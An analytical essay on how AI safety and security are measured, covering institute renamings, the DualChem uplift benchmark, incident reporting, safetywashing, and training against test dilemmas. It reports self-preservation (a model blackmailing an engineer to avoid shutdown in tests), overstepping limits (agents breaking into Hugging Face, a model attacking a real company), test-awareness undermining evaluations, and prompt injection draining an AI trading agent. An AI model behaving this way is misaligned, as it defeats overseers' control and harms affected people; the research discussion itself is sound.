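The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) read the new remit as covering only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. The Center compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is safe. It mainly feared that nobody would examine models that malfunction while running water systems, power grids or financial markets.

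The institute's later work largely contradicts that interpretation. Five months after the change it launched the Alignment Project, and in 2026 it reported the unauthorised actions of Mythos 5. Both concern models that may misbehave even when nobody is misusing them. So the government dropped bias and free speech from the stated remit, added work on crime and kept the research on loss of control. Part of the criticism still holds, because tests for jailbreaks and research on deceptive models could both miss an ordinary mistake by a model that runs a power grid.

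Some specialists doubted at the time that the new name mattered. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said some of the British safety work seemed to be continuing, including efforts to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, thought earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". But he feared that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, when it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

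### Three names in Washington

The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned NIST's US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The department said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate national security risks (it named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome.

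Some goals had disappeared before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that new instructions for its research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. CAISI's attention to foreign systems soon led to tests of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025. The tests covered jailbreaks and hijacked agents, as well as how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

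The institute's other work continued under each of its names. The data company Scale AI and the institute announced a testing partnership in February 2025, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first product, DualChem. It is a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale has tried the test on about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

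DualChem is meant to help measure uplift, which FedScoop defines as the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. Uplift is similar to added risk but is measured from a lower baseline. Suppose a novice can answer 10% of the questions alone, 40% with a search engine and 50% with a model. The uplift over the novice's own knowledge is 40 percentage points, but the model adds only 10 to what the search engine offers. Neither figure can be calculated from the model's accuracy alone, because both require a test with people. The government has not settled on a method. In November 2026, NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and invited comments until 22 February.

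On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch that day to discuss AI risks, Hindustan Times reports in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed there kept its name.

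In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that some agencies still use the term "AI". She also notes that "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Alignment researchers fear superintelligence in this sense. Someone searching federal documents for policy on such a system may now find a lot about ordinary chatbots.

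These cases suggest that new words alone change little. The American institute's name and priorities both changed in 2025, but a new administration had chosen both, so the new name may not have caused the new priorities. The 2026 order is a better test because it imposed a new word on every agency without giving each one a new measure of success. DualChem came out a month later and resulted from an agreement from early 2025. But this test covers a short period, and an official who has to justify a budget for "super intelligence" may eventually favour different projects.

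A law could make the centre's duties harder to change. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would give Congress, as well as the Commerce Department, a say in what the centre measures.

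### What belongs in an incident report

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has developed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO have considered building on it. *Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's website, warns that the security community may not adopt the framework because it omits information that security teams need. The article gives its writers' views, not the OECD's.

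The article divides incidents by whether an attacker caused them. In one accidental case, a British traffic camera misread the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In another, Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl. In one attack, fraudulent prompts allegedly led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, from its wallet.

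Product-safety practitioners want to know who was hurt, how badly and by which product. Security practitioners also need to know how an attacker could cause the same harm again. Suppose a home security camera fails to recognise some people as human. If the cause is a software flaw, a report can describe the people affected and the harm. If burglars have learned to alter their faces so that the camera ignores them, investigators also have to find out how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other products contain the same components. The OECD framework has no place for these details. But if every report had to include them, someone reporting discrimination or an injury by a robot would have to fill in details about an attack that never happened.

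The two groups also handle disclosure differently. Publicizing an accident warns other users without helping anyone do harm. Because publicizing an attack also informs other attackers, security teams often keep a little-known flaw secret until a patch is ready.

Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent with a flaw that will take 30 days to patch. If few attackers know about the flaw, they breach one firm a day, or 30 before the patch arrives. Publishing the flaw would attract enough attackers to breach 20 firms a day, but half the firms would immediately switch the agent off, leaving ten breaches a day, or 300 in total. If attackers already know about the flaw and are breaching 20 firms a day, secrecy leads to 600 breaches and publication to 300. A rule that required immediate publication of every incident would therefore increase breaches in the first case and reduce them in the second, and the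 OECD framework does not collect the information needed to tell which case applies.

The article proposes either explicitly excluding security incidents from the framework or adding extra fields that apply only to them. It leans towards extra fields, because they would keep the benefit of the existing international agreement. This seems to be the better choice, since often nobody knows when a report first comes in whether an attacker was involved, and with two unconnected systems a case could end up in the wrong one and stay there. The article acknowledges this problem and recommends a clear way to escalate a safety report into a security report. Its writers also work on AI vulnerability disclosure, so it mostly represents the security side. Product-safety regulators might reasonably worry that companies would label embarrassing accidents as security matters to keep them secret.

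The model break-ins of summer 2026 do not fit this division well. No person attacked Hugging Face, so the incident was not intentional in the ordinary sense, but it was hardly a simple accident, since agents found and used several software flaws. Hugging Face needed the technical details that a security report contains, while alignment researchers needed a record of what the agents wrote as they worked. A useful form would therefore ask separately whether a person intended the harm and whether someone could repeat the method.

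The article also states that all security incidents are harm events. Qi and colleagues would disagree, since they count poisoned training data as a security failure even if it harms nobody. A register that requires actual harm will omit attacks that failed only by luck.

### One product, two verdicts

Suppose two companies sell email agents. The first agent's model gives unsafe answers to 0.05% of AILuminate's prompts and earns the top grade. The agent's only task is to sort mail, but it can also read every file in the firm and make payments, so it fails ETSI's requirement on permissions. The second agent's model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts, 50 times the limit for the top grade. But this agent can only put each message into one of three folders, so it easily meets ETSI's requirement.

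Both results are valid. For sorting mail, the second agent is probably the safer product, because nobody sees its unsafe answers. For a service that talks to distressed teenagers, the first model would be the better choice, once the agent no longer had access to files and payments. The danger is that each company will advertise the test it passed, and buyers will take either result as proof of general safety.

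A single shared standard would seem to solve this. It would also save money. A company that faces five assessments at $50,000 each pays $250,000. If $30,000 of each pays for the same evidence, such as a list of the system's parts and permissions, collecting that evidence once would cut the total to $130,000. Small companies would benefit most. Common definitions would also let a regulator compare reports from different countries.

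A shared standard becomes a problem when it has to produce a single verdict. An agent that scores 95 out of 100 for safe answers and 20 for limits on damage averages 57.5, which doesn't show that one successful injection could empty a bank account. NIST writes that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which suggests using the lowest score, 20. But NIST also notes that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and using the lowest score would unfairly fail the mail sorter for answers that no one reads.

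Pass marks are therefore the strongest candidate for separate standards, and evidence and vocabulary for a shared one. ETSI already covers permissions, testing and recovery in one document without combining them into a single score. A buyer could go further and choose the measures before looking at products, by asking what would happen if the system failed in this particular job. For the mail sorter, the buyer would check its permissions and how quickly the firm could restore a misfiled message. For the teenagers' service, the buyer would check the rate of unsafe answers and how soon a person would notice one.

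## Effects on research agendas

Measures of success influence which problems researchers choose to study. Reviewers can compare two methods only if both have results on the same test, so researchers tend to choose problems that have such a test. A student whose method cuts the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 40% to 20% can show progress in a single table, while a student who studies how future systems might hide their aims has no comparable result to report, even though that problem may be more important.

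Automation may strengthen this preference. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and jailbreaks. They chose such failures partly because public benchmarks for many of them already existed, which is not true of harder problems such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. They measured success as

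share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours, and the gains held on a separate benchmark and in behavioural audits. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". If agents make the measurable part of the field much cheaper, laboratories may do far more of it, whether or not it is the most important part.

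### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, report a higher safety score and present that as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and blame it on companies that want good publicity, researchers who want safety grants, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

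They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation between models. For each safety benchmark, they calculated

capabilities correlation = rank correlation (capabilities score, safety score)

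The correlation is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are reversed. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
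| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

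Around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. The choice of formula could decide the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better, and which in simplified form is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on calibration had a correlation of 20.1%.

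A property with a high correlation can still be important, since people are better off with models that repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues argue that such properties will improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. This advice is sensible if the trend continues, but a correlation among 2024 models can't establish that it will. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, so it is hard to class as low or high, though the figures around 80% are clearly high.

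They go too far in their broader conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research and that measurement should replace it. They left out hidden triggers and several other subjects because these had no well-established benchmarks. A field that relied only on their method would struggle to start work on any danger that nobody had yet learned to measure.

### Better scores without better conduct

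Later work has examined whether training a model to do better on a safety test improves its conduct elsewhere, which a correlation across models cannot show. Anthropic's best-known safety test is a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The dilemmas also became a target for training.

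In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in the dilemmas.

| Added training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
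| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% or less |

The last two training sets were about equally good by this test. But on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the advice data gave the best overall result with a small fraction of the training material. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. They call such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

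The researchers conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it only the action. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, because the situations were similar and the main change was the added reasoning. The audit result is harder to interpret, because the 85-million-token set also contained ethical reasoning yet did worse than the advice data. The unfamiliar setting therefore probably mattered as well as the reasons. The quality of the answers also mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

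Two models can also learn different values from the same alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found this in models first trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. Such models might therefore score the same on a test that resembles the alignment training, despite their different values.

Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good results on misalignment tests: the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Its scores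 had improved a great deal, but they were a much weaker guide to how it behaves outside tests.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed only that some methods generalize further than others. Anthropic said in May that it had used its improved methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. That probably includes Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during a hacking test.

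Other researchers also see generalisation as the central problem. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls it the "fundamental challenge" of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. However, a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is an awkward measure, because a situation stops being unfamiliar once researchers train on it.

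### Interpretability teams change their goals

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a neural network produces its behaviour. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misconduct that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it could measure progress empirically.

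Both teams once counted an accurate description of part of a network as a success in itself, but now the description must also help someone find or fix a problem. This new measure of success only partly explains the change, and at Anthropic it may not have been the main cause. Lindsey points to the model break-ins and to newer models that solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. These developments made some questions urgent, and the team chose goals that addressed them. The drawback is that research needing ten years to produce anything useful will have more trouble competing for staff.

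### Who writes papers with whom

If different measures keep research communities apart, their members should rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for such a divide between AI safety, which they associate with control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 relevant ones. Of these, 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and under 10% both.

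They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, which was 83.1%. If authors who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had formed links at random, about 51% of the links would have joined people from the same group.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. For each link between the groups, there are therefore about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, stay within a group. These figures match only if the calculation uses just two groups. But 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to a side. Either way,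 the result doesn't show how many people already work on both subjects.

The method itself also makes co-authors' labels somewhat more similar. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so a paper with ten authors creates 45 links between people whose labels that paper helped determine.

Safety and ethics researchers are connected mostly through authors with many collaborators. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the results give it for authors.) Roytburg and Miller see this as a sign of fragility. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers regardless of subject.

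The divide also looks weaker in their data on distance than in the headline figure. Within five links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when labels are assigned at random. But an ethics researcher can reach only 15.0% of other ethics researchers, so part of the distance comes from how scattered ethics research is.

A co-authorship network shows who works together, but it doesn't show whether they share goals. Researchers with the same goal may never meet because they attend different conferences, and co-authors may disagree about what their result means. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields' topics overlap. But they also report that some ethics researchers argue that attention to extinction takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. This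 disagreement about priorities could itself keep people from collaborating. To test this, researchers could record which outcome each paper measures and check whether papers by teams from both fields measure both kinds of harm. The study also offers little evidence about security, because its filter excluded papers on ordinary cybersecurity.

### Proposals for combined assessment

Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks that require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat demographic groups fairly. They also want joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields. A shared test could reveal tradeoffs that separate tests miss. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. If security researchers report only the improved resistance to attacks and ethics researchers report only the loss of fairness,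 neither group's results will show the tradeoff.

Khlaaf proposes a broader combination in her paper on AI assurance, which she wrote in 2023 and posted as a preprint in June 2026. She treats a security threat as one kind of hazard and includes it in a safety assessment, alongside accidents and discrimination. A team with expertise in security, safety, law and policy lists the hazards of a particular use. The team rates each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), then adds safeguards and rates it again. For example, she gives a rating of 2B to a classifier that misses skin cancer on darker skin because of gaps in its training data.

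For an email agent that also sorts job applications, part of the assessment might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Hazard | Cause | Rating before | Safeguard | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret leaves the firm | Prompt injection | 1C | No access to the secret | 1E |
| Customer's order disappears | Model error | 3B | Daily backup | 4B |
| Qualified applicants get no reply | Biased training data | 2B | A person checks rejections | 2D |

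The table puts security, safety and ethics in one document without combining them into a single total. It also shows where specialists disagree. Two might accept that losing the trade secret would be catastrophic but differ over whether such a loss is occasional or improbable. The table's weakness is that it depends on frequency estimates, and Khlaaf leaves open how to make them for AI systems.

A single score would be easier to publish and compare, but it would hide disagreements about how to weight the measures behind it. Suppose model A scores 90 for resisting jailbreaks and 60 for fairness, while model B scores 70 and 85. If both measures count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If jailbreak resistance counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. Two researchers can accept all four scores and still disagree about which model is better because they weight the measures differently, and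 a reader who sees only the totals will not know why they disagree.

Averaging safety scores could also hide the effect of capability. If a larger model gains ten points for truthfulness and loses six for avoiding sycophancy, the average rises by two points, and its developer can announce safety progress even though the model flatters its users more. Separate pass marks for truthfulness and sycophancy would prevent this.

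Researchers will still want one number to optimise, especially if agents run the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should check each gain with an audit that isn't used for scoring or training.
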